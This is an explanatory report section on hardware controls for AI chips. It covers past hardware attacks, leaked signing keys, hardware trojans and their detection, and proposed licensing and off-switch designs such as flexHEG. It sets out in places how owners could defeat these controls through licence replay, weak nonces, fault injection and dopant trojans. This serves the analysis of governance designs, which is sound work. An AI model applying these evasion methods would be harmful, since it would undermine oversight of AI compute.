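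Encryption can protect those links, but it failed in the Dallas DS5002FP, a processor used in payment terminals and pay television. The processor kept its key inside a protected chip and its encrypted program in ordinary memory outside. A European signals agency had described the DS5000 series, to which it belonged, as the most secure processors on general sale. Kuhn broke the DS5002FP without opening the chip, in less than three months, using a personal computer and about $300 of equipment.

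The Dallas processor encrypted data one byte at a time and ran whatever the external memory supplied. Kuhn fed it more than 300 altered instructions a second and observed their effects. At that rate, he could try all 65,536 combinations of two bytes in under four minutes. He gradually learned how to encrypt his own instructions and used them to make the processor output its memory. His attack never triggered the circuits that would have erased the key.

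Current link encryption can use much larger blocks and detect alterations, which would stop Kuhn's method. A designer still has to choose between a small enclosure, whose security depends on the encrypted links, and a large one with more heat, false alarms and repairs to manage. FlexHEG is one proposal for such an enclosure (see "Licensed chips and sealed enclosures proposed for AI hardware").

Arms control provides a precedent for leaving a sealed device with a hostile state. Anderson and Kuhn knew of only two packages designed to withstand a class III attacker with unsupervised access, both for verifying treaties. One held sensors for monitoring missiles and never went into service. The other held earthquake sensors for detecting nuclear tests. Engineers put these sensors in a steel tube, lowered it into a drill hole and filled the hole with concrete. The structure was so solid that the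 sensors would probably detect any attempt to tamper with them, and inspectors could make surprise visits.

From these examples, Anderson and Kuhn concluded that a massive structure combined with surprise inspections could give a reasonable chance of detecting tampering. Being nearly certain of preventing the loss of a key would require explosives and guards. An accelerator can't be buried in concrete because it has to be cooled, connected and repaired. But a verifier worried about secret disabling mainly needs to detect tampering, so an enclosure that a state could eventually defeat would still be useful if the state could not repair the damage before an inspector arrived.

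## Leaked signing keys and hidden circuits

A sealed enclosure can reveal whether someone has interfered with a chip since it left the factory, but not whether the chip was sound when it left. If a thief has copied the manufacturer's signing key, or a factory has altered the circuits, the seal stays intact and the finished chip can pass every check.

### How a leaked key makes altered firmware look genuine

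Anyone with a copy of the manufacturer's signing key can sign firmware that will pass secure boot. An owner with the key could delete the licence check from the firmware, sign the new version and load it, and the chip would start normally. Every chip that checks firmware against that key would accept the same altered version, so a leaked key would be a class break.

Attestation may still expose the change, because the altered firmware's fingerprint would not be on the approved list. But if the leaked key also covers the firmware that measures the chip or signs its reports, the owner can alter that firmware to report approved fingerprints.

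### Nvidia's driver certificates

In early 2022, the hacking group Lapsus$ published about 20 gigabytes of data stolen from Nvidia. The data included two certificates for signing Windows drivers and programs, according to HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware*. Researchers soon found malware that carried Nvidia's signature.

The certificates had expired in 2014 and 2018, but Windows still accepted them for drivers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware*. Microsoft had tightened its rules for drivers but exempted certificates created before 29 July 2015. One of the stolen certificates was created two days before that cutoff, according to ThreatDown's *Stolen Nvidia certificates used to sign malware*.

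A security consultant quoted in ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* (2022) expected Microsoft to add the certificates to its revocation list, which would stop Windows from loading the malicious drivers. Blocking a whole certificate would probably also block genuine older drivers signed with it. Microsoft can write narrower rules that combine a certificate with a file's name or version, but according to NIST's *CVE-2025-59033*, Windows does not enforce them on computers without an extra protection for system code.

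Windows accepts software signed with these stolen certificates, but the GPU does not accept firmware signed with them. An H100 checks its firmware against a public key in its own root of trust, so the certificates would not let an owner alter that firmware or forge an attestation. They also would not let a miner install an altered BIOS on a card with the mining limiter.

### MSI's Boot Guard keys

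The next leak came much closer to a chip's root of trust. In 2023, a ransomware group called Money Message stole 1.5 terabytes of data from the computer maker MSI and released private keys along with source code. Binarly's *Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys* (2023), an analysis by a firmware-security company, found keys for signing the firmware images of 57 products and Intel Boot Guard keys for 166. (An earlier count, in Help Net Security's *MSI’s firmware, Intel Boot Guard private keys leaked*, gave 116 for Boot Guard.)

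Intel's Boot Guard protects a computer's start-up firmware. Code signed by Intel runs first and checks a file called the Key Manifest against a fingerprint in the chipset's fuses. The Key Manifest is used to verify a second file, which is used to verify the first block of firmware. An attacker could sign both files with the leaked keys and so produce altered firmware that passed every check. Binarly concluded that this made Boot Guard "completely ineffective" on the affected devices.

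Intel told the technology site ServeTheHome that computer manufacturers generate these keys and that they are not Intel's own signing keys (*Intel Boot Guard OEM Private Key Allegedly Leaked*, 2023). That should have limited the damage to one company's products, but Binarly had found devices from Intel and Supermicro that used the same Boot Guard key, which had leaked in a Lenovo data breach in 2022. Binarly suspected that Intel was generating keys for some manufacturers. The MSI files also contained a key for unlocking debugging functions, and Binarly found that key on devices from HP, Lenovo and three other companies.

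MSI cannot revoke its Boot Guard keys on computers it has already sold, because nobody can change the fingerprint in the fuses. Devices therefore remain vulnerable years after a leak, as Matrosov and Pagani (2025) explained in *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management*. They also described a 2025 leak in which a firmware update package from the computer maker Clevo contained Boot Guard private keys.

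An AI chip could store fingerprints of several keys in its fuses, and an update could blow a fuse to retire a leaked key. But an owner could refuse the update, so the verifier would need a trustworthy report of which keys each chip still accepted. The leaked key might let the owner falsify that report.

### Test keys in finished products

PKfail, a security flaw found in 2024, began with test keys in sample code from American Megatrends International (AMI), which supplies start-up firmware to computer makers. AMI labelled the keys "DO NOT TRUST" and expected manufacturers to replace them, but many did not.

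The key was the Platform Key, which controls the lists of software that a PC's Secure Boot feature allows or forbids. Anyone with the private half of the key can change those lists and run unapproved software while Secure Boot still appears to be on. Binarly's *PKfail* reported 22 untrusted keys and almost 900 affected devices. More than 10% of the firmware images Binarly examined contained such a key, and the oldest dated from 2012. One private key was public on the code-sharing site GitHub for about six months in 2023, in a file protected by a four-character password.

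Binarly then offered a free checking service. According to Matrosov and Pagani, users submitted 13,125 firmware images, and 1,380 (10.5%) had untrusted keys. TechSpot reported that the affected products included voting machines, medical devices and cash machines.

This problem is easier to fix because the Platform Key is stored in rewritable memory. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to security flaws, advised owners to install updated firmware and pointed them to a tool for replacing the key. Matrosov and Pagani had found almost no new firmware with the problem in 2025.

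| | Nvidia, 2022 | MSI, 2023 | PKfail, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Kind of key** | Windows driver-signing certificate | Computer maker's Boot Guard keys | Secure Boot Platform Key |
| **What the key can approve** | Drivers and programs | Start-up firmware | Changes to the lists of allowed software |
| **Devices affected** | Windows computers that accept the old certificates | 166 products, by Binarly's count | Almost 900 |
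| **What revocation can do** | Block drivers, perhaps including genuine ones | Protect new hardware, not computers already sold | Replace the key on existing devices |

A poor choice of key inside the processor caused the AMD microcode flaw described earlier. Researchers at Google noticed that a key in AMD's first Zen processors was the example key from a NIST publication, where anyone could have looked it up, and that AMD kept using it until at least Zen 4.

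Altered firmware can carry a valid signature even if no key leaks, because a manufacturer could sign a special version for a favoured customer or on its government's orders.

### Trojans too small to look like circuits

Nvidia designs its GPUs, but a separate company, called a foundry, makes them. Someone who alters the design files on their way to production could add a hardware trojan, a hidden change that makes the chip misbehave. A trojan that disabled a licence check could leave the firmware untouched, so secure boot and attestation would work normally. An update could not remove the trojan.

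Some trojans add no visible circuit. In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013), Becker, Regazzoni, Paar and Burleson left the wires and the shapes of the transistors the same and changed only the dopants, the impurities that determine how each part of a transistor conducts electricity. They applied this to the design of an Intel random number generator and showed that its output could pass standard tests while having as few as 32 unpredictable bits instead of 128.

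Such a trojan could be enough to steal an attestation key. TEE.fail showed that anyone who learns the secret number *k* behind one signature can compute the private key. If *k* came from the sabotaged generator, an attacker who knew about the trojan would have to try at most 2³² values, about 4.3 billion. At an assumed million guesses per second, the search would take no more than 72 minutes. The chip's owner would not need to open the chip or disturb its voltage.

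A trojan can also use an analogue effect, which ordinary tests of digital logic may miss. In *A2* (2016), Yang, Hicks, Dong, Austin and Sylvester built one into a working processor. A tiny capacitor collected a little charge whenever a nearby wire switched, and in normal use the charge leaked away. A rare sequence of instructions made the wire switch often enough to fill the capacitor, which then flipped a bit that gave the attacker's program full privileges. A factory test would be unlikely to run that sequence by chance. *T-TER* (2019) proposes routing important wires so that attaching such a trojan would leave evidence.

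### Comparing chips with their design files

The obvious way to look for a trojan is to photograph the chip and compare it with its design. In 2023, researchers at Ruhr University Bochum and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy tested this on four chips, made with 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometre processes. Smaller numbers mean newer processes with smaller circuits.

The chips were already made, so the researchers altered the design files instead and checked whether colleagues could find the differences. The colleagues prepared the chips with chemicals and mechanical tools, took thousands of electron-microscope images and used software to compare each standard cell, a small ready-made circuit, with the design. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, they found 37 of the 40 changes, and the three they missed were all on the 28-nanometre chip.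 They also had about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells.

The method did poorly on one kind of change at 28 nanometres, despite its overall figure of 37 out of 40. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) separated out the 24 changes in which one standard cell had replaced another, six on each chip, and tested a new method on the same images.

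| Generation | Replacements found in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Replacements found by the 2026 method | False alarms with the 2026 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | More than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The new method compares the positions of vias, small vertical connections that appear as bright dots in the images. It detected every replacement, but on the 65-nanometre chip it misidentified thousands of bright blemishes as vias.

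The method caught all 24 of these replacements, but it might miss those made by a careful attacker. Dorschel and colleagues looked for cells that do different jobs but have identical via patterns. They found five such pairs at 28 nanometres and one each at 90 and 40. Most were opposites, such as a buffer, which passes a signal on unchanged, and an inverter, which turns a 1 into a 0. Better microscopes of the same type would not tell the cells in a pair apart. Imaging that reveals dopants might, but it would be costly across a whole chip.

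To show what such a swap could do, the researchers altered the design of a small open-source processor. Replacing two cells at 28 nanometres, or three at 65, made the processor's check on a program's privileges always succeed. They did not manufacture the altered versions. This trojan would be easy to notice in use, because programs would gain access that the processor should refuse. Keeping it hidden until a secret trigger would require many more changes.

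The designer can defend against these particular swaps by avoiding the nine cell types in the five identical pairs, so that an attacker has no lookalike to replace. In the 28-nanometre test design, this increased the chip's area by only 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%.

### How far the 28-nanometre results apply to AI chips

Current AI GPUs come from much newer generations, such as 5 and 3 nanometres. Dorschel and colleagues expect cells to become even harder to tell apart as they shrink. That is plausible, but they examined only one 28-nanometre cell library, and the trend was not steady among the older libraries, where the 40-nanometre one had the fewest close lookalikes. The detection rates are therefore a reason for concern about newer chips, but they can't be used to predict the rates for those chips.

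Size is a more certain obstacle. The area inspected in 2023 measured about two square millimetres, according to Help Net Security's *How to combat hardware Trojans by detecting microchip manipulations*. An H100's main piece of silicon measures 814, about 400 times as much, and packs far more circuits into each square millimetre. The 2023 false-alarm rate was about one in 3,000 cells. At that rate, a chip with a billion cells (an illustrative number) would produce

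1,000,000,000 / 3,000 ≈ 333,000 false alarms.

At one minute each, an analyst would need about 5,600 hours to review them. An inspector could examine only the security processor, but would miss a trojan elsewhere that bypassed it.

Inspection also destroys the chip, so the verifier has to rely on samples. One sample may be enough if the foundry altered every chip in the same way. If only 1% of the chips contained the trojan, the verifier would need to destroy 299 randomly chosen chips to have a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip (1 − 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 95%). The inspection would also have to recognise the trojan in that chip.

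Comparing a chip with its design also assumes that the design itself has no backdoor. The comparison is useful to Nvidia if it suspects the foundry. It does not help a government that suspects Nvidia, because a chip made from a design with a backdoor would still match the design.

### China's questions about the H20

China raised that suspicion publicly in July 2025, when its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, reported that the regulator cited American experts' claims that the chips could track users' locations or be shut down remotely. A few weeks earlier, the US government had reversed its restriction on H20 sales to China.

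Nvidia denied that the H20 had any backdoor, and CSIS reports no technical evidence for the allegation. But China had no easy way to confirm the denial. It could take H20s apart, but without Nvidia's design files it would have to work out what billions of transistors were meant to do. Even the correct design files would not show what firmware Nvidia might sign later.

A government with such doubts can keep its chips off the internet, which makes remote tracking or shutdown much harder. The chips also couldn't answer a location check, so the verifier couldn't tell from the lack of response whether the buyer was cautious or a smuggler.

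### Nvidia's case against kill switches, and the replies

In the Nvidia post that also cited the Clipper chip, David Reber Jr. argued for the company that a built-in off-switch would be a "gift to hackers" and would create a single point of failure in hardware used for medical scanners and air-traffic radar. He compared the switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. He also rejected the comparison with features that let people find or erase a lost phone, because those are optional and the user controls them.

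The MSI leak supports his warning about single points of failure. If an off-switch depended on one secret key, someone who stole that key might be able to stop every chip that accepted it. But Nvidia already has some of this power, because it signs the firmware that its GPUs run. Someone who stole Nvidia's signing key and could load firmware onto a GPU could presumably disable that GPU today. An off-switch would add to the danger by letting a thief stop chips remotely, without replacing their firmware.

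Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that they are not asking for an off-switch. CSIS, which is sceptical of the bill, summarises their case. The version introduced in May 2025 covered data-centre chips rather than consumer products and barred features that would weaken cybersecurity or disable a chip without due process. It left some measures, such as slowing chips down, for later study. Supporters say that a location check would only give investigators a reason to look more closely, without changing the chip's performance or collecting users' data.

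This answers Reber's parking-brake comparison better than it answers his point about consent. A stolen location system might reveal where chips are, but it could not stop them from working. However, an optional feature that the user controls is useless against a user who wants it off. Nvidia itself has since moved away from purely voluntary software by requiring some overseas cloud companies to run Fleet Intelligence.

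Critics also worry about losing customers. CSIS points to Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, which have reconsidered buying the American F-35 fighter partly because they worry about US control through its software. CSIS also expects China to present even limited tracking as a reason to buy Chinese chips. Losing customers could also weaken export controls, since US rules on chip design have little effect on buyers who switch to a foreign supplier.

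### The same manufacturer, trusted and distrusted

Suppose the United States and China agree to limit the size of their training runs, and every chip has a meter designed by Nvidia. American officials have good reasons to trust the meter because they can question Nvidia's engineers, inspect its records and prosecute it for lying. Chinese officials have reason to distrust it because a government with that authority over Nvidia can also give it secret orders.

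China would fear that the meter might do more than the agreement allowed, such as reporting on Chinese research. It would also fear that Nvidia might sign special firmware that undercounted the work done on American chips. This would be secret disabling with the manufacturer's help, and China would still receive valid signatures from genuine chips. The United States would have the same fears if a Chinese company designed the meter.

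Letting each state choose its own supplier would not help, because each would then have to trust the other's choice. A design that both states could audit would be a better starting point (see "Licensed chips and sealed enclosures proposed for AI hardware"). Once they agreed that the design had no hidden circuits, imaging could help them check whether the finished chips matched it. But Nvidia would have to show a rival state how part of its product works, and both states would need a way to approve each new firmware version.

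## Licensed chips and sealed enclosures proposed for AI hardware

FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), the most ambitious of three designs published since 2024, is a proposed control that rival states could audit together. The other two, offline licensing and embedded off-switches, have the narrower purpose of stopping a chip that has not recently received a signed licence. James Petrie wrote or co-wrote the papers on all three, and most of the objections discussed here come from those papers.

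### Why stopping by default makes secret disabling harder

If a meter only reports, the chip runs at full speed whether the meter is accurate, broken or missing. An owner can therefore disable the meter and hide this by continuing to send convincing records. The owner can write those records on a laptop with a copied attestation key.

A chip that stops by default needs a valid licence to keep running, and a forged report does not restart it. To run it without one, the owner has to change what happens inside every chip they want to use. Many mistakes in doing so, such as damaging a circuit or losing a stored count, leave the chip stopped.

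The licence also has to expire. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, point out that an owner controls which messages reach a chip and could block a command to stop. If the owner blocks a licence renewal, the chip stops when its current licence expires. Engineers call this a dead man's switch, after the handle that a train driver must hold to keep the train moving.

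Stopping by default makes a control harder to disable, but it does not reveal a successful attack. An owner who removed the halt could keep requesting licences that the chip no longer needed, and would look like an ordinary customer to the verifier. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest issuing each new licence only after auditors have received evidence that recent work followed the rules. An owner who stopped reporting would then be unable to use the chip, but one who submitted a convincing false report would still get a licence.

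### Offline licensing with existing firmware

CNAS and RAND had already described offline licensing in outline. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, worked out a minimal version that a chipmaker could deliver as a firmware update. A regulator signs the licences, which set the allowance in clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles. At an assumed 1.5 billion cycles per second, that lasts

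10¹⁵ / (1.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 667,000 seconds ≈ 7.7 days.

After secure boot, the chip follows three steps:

1. The firmware looks for a licence with the regulator's signature, the right chip identity and a number higher than any the chip has already used. Without one, the chip refuses to compute.
2. The firmware permanently records the licence number and adds the allowance to a meter.
3. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

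The meter counts cycles, so the chip doesn't need to detect what kind of work it is doing, a requirement that weakened Nvidia's mining limiter. Petrie roughly estimates that a proof of concept would take three months to develop and a more robust version six. Any unused allowance disappears when the chip loses power. This inconveniences honest owners, but it prevents anyone from preserving or restoring a count by cutting the power.

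The chip does need to remember which licences it has used. Ordinary flash memory is unsuitable because an owner could copy its contents and write the old copy back later. Fuses cannot be reset, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If it had 100 and each licence used one, then over a five-year life each licence would have to last

5 × 365 / 100 ≈ 18 days.

Alternatively, the chip could generate a random request each time it starts and wait for the regulator to sign it. This requires no permanent record, but the owner would need the regulator's approval for every restart.

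Nvidia's product brief for a version of the H100 describes secure boot and protection against old firmware. Petrie infers from this that the chip has the necessary security features, but the brief does not show how much protected memory is free for recording licences.

An owner could defeat this control by successfully attacking any one of the signature check, the meter or the halt. Voltage faults defeated start-up checks on the Xbox One and the RP2350. A failed attempt would usually just crash the chip, but a successful one could go unnoticed because the attestation might still list approved firmware. Petrie proposes comparing several meters and cancelling the remaining allowance if they disagree. The paper offers no specific defence for the halt, since a defence would depend on how the chip stops work.

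Owners of chips already sold would have to install the new firmware and permanently block the old version, and an owner who planned to evade the control would refuse. Petrie suggests making the update a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future purchases, but neither incentive would persuade a smuggler.

### Thousands of off-switches in the circuits

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, into each chip rather than relying on a single licence check in firmware. Each block performs a minor but essential task, such as routing data left or right according to the first bit of its address. If a block stops, its part of the computation stops or produces wrong results.

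Each block keeps its own allowance under four rules:

- The allowance starts at zero whenever the power comes on.
- It rises by a set amount when the block receives a valid licence.
- It falls by one with each operation the block performs.
- At zero, the block halts the task it controls.

To request a licence, the block generates a single-use random number, or nonce. The owner passes the nonce to the authoriser, who signs it, and the block checks the signature against a public key built into its wiring. The chip stores no secret key for the owner to extract, which is a major advantage over a control that depends on an attestation key.

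The allowance needs a surprisingly large counter. If a block performs a billion operations a second and a licence should last 30 days, the counter must hold

10⁹ × 30 × 86,400 = 2.592 × 10¹⁵.

The block needs a 52-bit counter, which can hold about 4.50 × 10¹⁵, because a 51-bit counter can hold only about 2.25 × 10¹⁵, which is too little. With a 32-bit counter, the block would need a new licence every 4.3 seconds.

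Making the counter much larger than necessary would help an attacker. Flipping the highest bit of a 52-bit counter from 0 to 1 adds 26 days of operation, but doing the same to a 64-bit counter adds 292 years. Petrie suggests giving each block several redundant counters so that altering one bit is not enough.

The blocks would take up little space. Petrie estimates that each needs about 40,000 transistors, mostly for checking signatures, so 10,000 blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

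An owner would have to disable most of these blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. Suppose each alteration works 99.9% of the time and failures are independent. The chance of altering all 10,000 blocks successfully is

0.999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000045, or about 1 in 22,000.

The real odds might be better for the owner, because manufacturers routinely sell GPUs with faulty sections switched off, and an owner might manage without a few sections too. Even so, the owner would lose part of the chip in most failed alterations. If enough alterations succeeded, the verifier would receive no warning, since the blocks only request licences and do not report on the chip's condition.

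The main threat Petrie considers is a secret non-state project with a budget of about $1 billion, aimed at unlocking more than 10,000 chips. That budget allows up to $100,000 per chip, enough for considerable physical work on each. Petrie treats resisting a nation-state as a more ambitious goal.

### When every block has the same flaw

The calculation above assumes that the blocks fail independently, but identical circuits have the same flaws. If the signature checker accepted a certain kind of malformed licence, an owner could send one to every block using software alone. This would be a class break, and no firmware update could correct it because the flaw would be in the circuits.

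A weak random number generator could also let an owner reuse licences. In Petrie's example, a million chips with a thousand blocks each need two licences per block per day, which would use 3.65 trillion nonces over five years. The chance that a new 128-bit nonce matches any of these is about 1 in 10²⁶.

But suppose a saboteur altered the generators, as in the dopant trojan described earlier, and left only 32 unpredictable bits. If every chip then drew from the same 4.3 billion possible nonces, an owner of 10,000 such chips would receive

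10,000 × 1,000 × 2 = 20 million licences a day.

After 215 days, the owner would have received as many licences as there were possible nonces. Because some nonces would repeat, the licences would cover about 63% of the possible values. The owner could use the saved licences to answer those nonces without contacting the authoriser, and could restart the chip to get a new nonce whenever it produced one that wasn't covered.

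The authoriser could detect this much earlier by keeping a list of the nonces. The first day's 20 million requests should include about 47,000 pairs with matching nonces, whereas a sound generator would produce none.

Petrie proposes mixing several designs on the same chip so that one flaw doesn't affect every block. Some blocks could replace the random nonce with a block number and a permanent counter. Others could use a different cipher, or no cipher at all. In the version without a cipher, the block and the authoriser share 10,000 secret bits, and the nonce determines which 50 of them each licence must contain. After 100 licences, at most half the secret bits have been revealed, so an owner would typically know 25 of the next 50 and have to guess the rest. At one guess a second, trying all 2²⁵ combinations would take about 388 days.

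These alternatives also have weaknesses. The owner could try to extract a shared secret. A permanent counter needs an extra voltage supply to write to its antifuses, and Petrie acknowledges that an attacker might disable that supply. The block could then repeat a nonce and accept an old licence.

### How flexHEG would check the work itself

A licence limits how long a chip runs, but flexHEG is also meant to check what the chip does. The design combines a small, open-source guarantee processor with an enclosure that protects the processor and the AI chip from tampering. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the flexHEG work, which builds on a concept by David "davidad" Dalrymple.

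Petrie and Aarne recommend making the guarantee processor part of an interlock, a component on the only path by which data and instructions enter or leave the AI chip. If the processor sat beside that path, the owner could feed it false readings while the real data bypassed it. Because all data passes through the interlock, it can encrypt or block outgoing data, and disconnecting it isolates the AI chip. Designing the interlock also requires little information about how the chip works internally, which Nvidia might not want to share.

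The quickest option may be to adapt the network card that connects a server to the rest of a data centre, but that card does not handle the traffic GPUs exchange directly over NVLink. The enclosure might therefore have to surround a whole group of GPUs, or the designer could place the interlock closer to each chip, where it would have to handle far more data. Petrie and Aarne put the H100's bandwidth at about 128 gigabytes per second on the route to the network, 900 over NVLink and 3,000 to memory.

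To add up the operations in a large training run, each interlock keeps a list of the chips that could have contributed to its data and the highest operation count received from each. It sends this list with any results. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back to A. The list shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. A single running total would add B's 3,000 to A's 2,000 and give 5,000. For a million chips, the list would take only about 30 megabytes.

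An owner could try to break a large run into smaller ones by presenting the results of one run as outside data for the next. Petrie and Aarne propose auditing where outside data came from, or delaying its use. If each run were limited to 10²⁶ operations, a developer would need ten runs to reach 10²⁷, and a three-month delay between runs would add 27 months in total.

The guarantee processor could also check a sample of the calculations. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be as powerful as one of the 192 main computing units in a Blackwell GPU, which would let it repeat about 0.5% of the work. If the owner falsified 600 results and could not predict which ones it would check, the chance of catching at least one would be

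1 − 0.995⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

An owner who had to falsify only one result would have a 99.5% chance of escaping this check.

### What the enclosure and updates add

The type of enclosure depends on whether flexHEG only verifies claims or also enforces rules. For verification, a tamper-evident enclosure is enough if someone inspects it. For enforcement, the enclosure must respond to tampering by erasing its keys and permanently disabling the AI chip, because a state that openly breaks an agreement will not care about leaving traces. It could disable the chip by, for example, blowing fuses throughout it or damaging it with a voltage surge. Petrie and colleagues would keep the disabling mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

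An owner would have to open the enclosure without triggering the response, or find a flaw in the guarantee processor that could be exploited without opening the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne concede that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures and that the cost per device is hard to estimate. (The attack record is in "How smart cards and hardware security modules hold up when opened.") A failed attempt should stop an enforcing device or leave visible damage on one that only reports. A successful attempt could go unnoticed, and if it exposed the signing key, the owner could also write false reports.

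The guarantee processor would accept new rules or firmware only if at least *k* of *n* authorised parties had signed them. Since an owner could refuse to install an update, each licence would state the oldest firmware version it permits. If licences lasted three months, an owner could exploit a known flaw for up to three months after the fix. Embedded off-switches are simpler and have fewer places for flaws, but more of flexHEG's flaws can be repaired.

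| What goes wrong | Offline licensing | Embedded off-switches | FlexHEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A thief copies the licensing key** | Can license any chip until its owner installs firmware with a new key | Can license every chip with that key in its wiring, permanently | Needs *k* keys, which an update can replace |
| **All chips share a flaw** | Firmware is repairable, read-only code is not | Permanent, unless other types of block still work | Firmware is repairable, the enclosure is not |
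| **An owner replays an old licence** | Works if the owner can restore the memory that records used licences | Works if a nonce repeats | May work if the owner can reset the clock or counter that times the licence |
| **Some chips lack the control** | Chips already sold keep their old firmware | The factory leaves out blocks, or leaves a data path without one | Someone diverts AI chips before the guarantee processor is added |

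Requiring several signatures would also make a stolen key less useful in the two licensing designs. Petrie also suggests giving different batches of chips different keys for their embedded blocks. But those keys are part of the circuit pattern, so each change would require altering at least one of the masks used to print the chip.

To detect missing blocks, Petrie proposes auditing the layout and taking apart a sample of finished chips. A change present in only a few chips would take a large sample to find, as with hardware trojans. The guarantee processor would be harder to leave out if it were built into the main chip rather than added later, because the same masks would print both.

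### Development time and running costs

Petrie and Aarne divide the development of flexHEG into four projects.

| Project | Estimated work |
|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | 2–10 person-years |
| Guarantee processor, including a study of existing options | 12–44 person-years |
| Recording and checking individual calculations | About 24 person-years |
| Checking whole workloads against the rules | 14 person-years or more |

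These total 52 to 92 person-years, or more if the last project grows. Petrie and Aarne expect a budget of $10 million to $100 million, and deployment in two to four years if engineers can add the parts to existing hardware. They published this in April 2025 and hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, which would require meeting the two-year estimate.

Building the parts into new AI chips would take longer. The two authors estimate one to four years to change the leading designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 for the new chips to replace older ones in frontier AI development, a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Until then, an owner could use older chips without the control.

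They guess that developers would accept a cost increase of 1–2% in typical cases, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% with strong political support. They also estimate that encrypting an H100's NVLink traffic would use about 3% of its computing power, and encrypting all its memory traffic would use 11%, although dedicated circuits might reduce this. Asad and Grunseid measured a larger slowdown when training on Blackwell, so these estimates may be too low.

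Embedded off-switches need little chip area, but Petrie acknowledges that they could complicate the layout and would require substantial help from chip designers.

### How redundant switches can cause false shutdowns

Large clusters are already interrupted often, and a licensing fault could add to these interruptions. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, or 8.6 times a day.

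Having thousands of blocks makes a chip harder to unlock, but it also creates thousands of ways to stop it by accident. Suppose each block wrongly halted once in 100,000 years (an illustrative rate). A chip with 10,000 blocks would then halt once every ten years, and a cluster of 16,000 chips would have

16,000 / 10 = 1,600 false halts a year, or about 4.4 a day.

Petrie replies that designers can control this risk with the methods they already use for a chip's many other circuits. That is plausible for manufacturing defects, because factories can test for them. It is less reassuring for the glitch detectors Petrie suggests adding, which would reset a block's allowance when they sense an attack. Earlier devices showed that such detectors are prone to false alarms.

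A lost connection to the authoriser could stop a whole data centre. Petrie proposes licences that last for days, with satellite links or physical deliveries as a backup. Longer licences would give honest owners more time to fix the connection, but also give thieves more time to use stolen chips. With FlexHEG's tamper response, a false alarm might destroy an accelerator instead of pausing it.

### Who could abuse the switch

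A licence issuer can stop a chip by refusing to renew its licence. Nvidia's objection that an off-switch creates a single point of failure therefore applies to any system with only one issuer. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a global system for controlling computing would have significant potential for abuse, and they propose sharing control among several states.

Requiring more signatures on a licence makes it harder to forge but easier for states to block. If a licence needs signatures from *k* of *n* states, a thief must steal *k* keys to forge one, but *n* − *k* + 1 states can shut down the chips by refusing to sign. With five states and three required signatures, both numbers are three. If all five had to sign, a thief would need five keys, but any single state could shut down everyone's chips. If one signature were enough, shutting down the chips would take refusals from all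 five states, but a thief would need only one key.

Another safeguard is a baseline ruleset, a minimum set of uses that remain permitted when a licence expires. For example, it might always allow small clusters and approved models to run. Petrie and colleagues compare this to a bill of rights. The issuer could not easily force owners to update the baseline, so a loophole in it could last as long as the chip.

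Dalrymple's original vision would also have permanently limited what future rules could require, for example by banning any rule that made chips report to the authorities. Petrie and colleagues concluded this was probably infeasible for early versions. Engineers would have to define a "backdoor" or "kill switch" precisely enough for unchangeable firmware to detect one, and get that firmware almost perfect at the first attempt.

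FlexHEG could also be configured only to verify claims, leaving governments to punish violations. Petrie and colleagues argue that this would give states no new coercive power. This configuration would reduce the danger of abuse but lose the protection of stopping the chip by default.

As a compromise, owners could voluntarily lock their chips to agreed rules for a fixed period and prove to others that the chips were locked. Two states could take turns locking part of their fleets, so neither would have to commit everything first. Each could also renew its commitment well before it expired, so a missed renewal would warn the other state that it might be planning to leave.

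### What anyone has built or tested

A short search found no working prototype of offline licensing or embedded off-switches, no complete flexHEG system, and no independent test of any of the three from 2025 or 2026. The two licensing papers are design studies. Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that measures power use but give no results from it.

Work on individual parts of sealed enclosures is further along than work on complete ones. *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025), a summary of a BSides Las Vegas talk, reports eight attempts to destroy GPU hardware as a tamper response. Some failed, and none used a tamper sensor. Götte and Scheuermann (2026), in *High Fidelity Security Mesh Monitoring using Low-Cost, Embedded Time Domain Reflectometry*, studied cheaper ways to monitor the wire meshes that detect intrusion. Nobody appears to have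 published a test that combines such a sensor with a disabling mechanism on a working AI accelerator, so any estimate of the cost of defeating a complete enclosure is still a guess.

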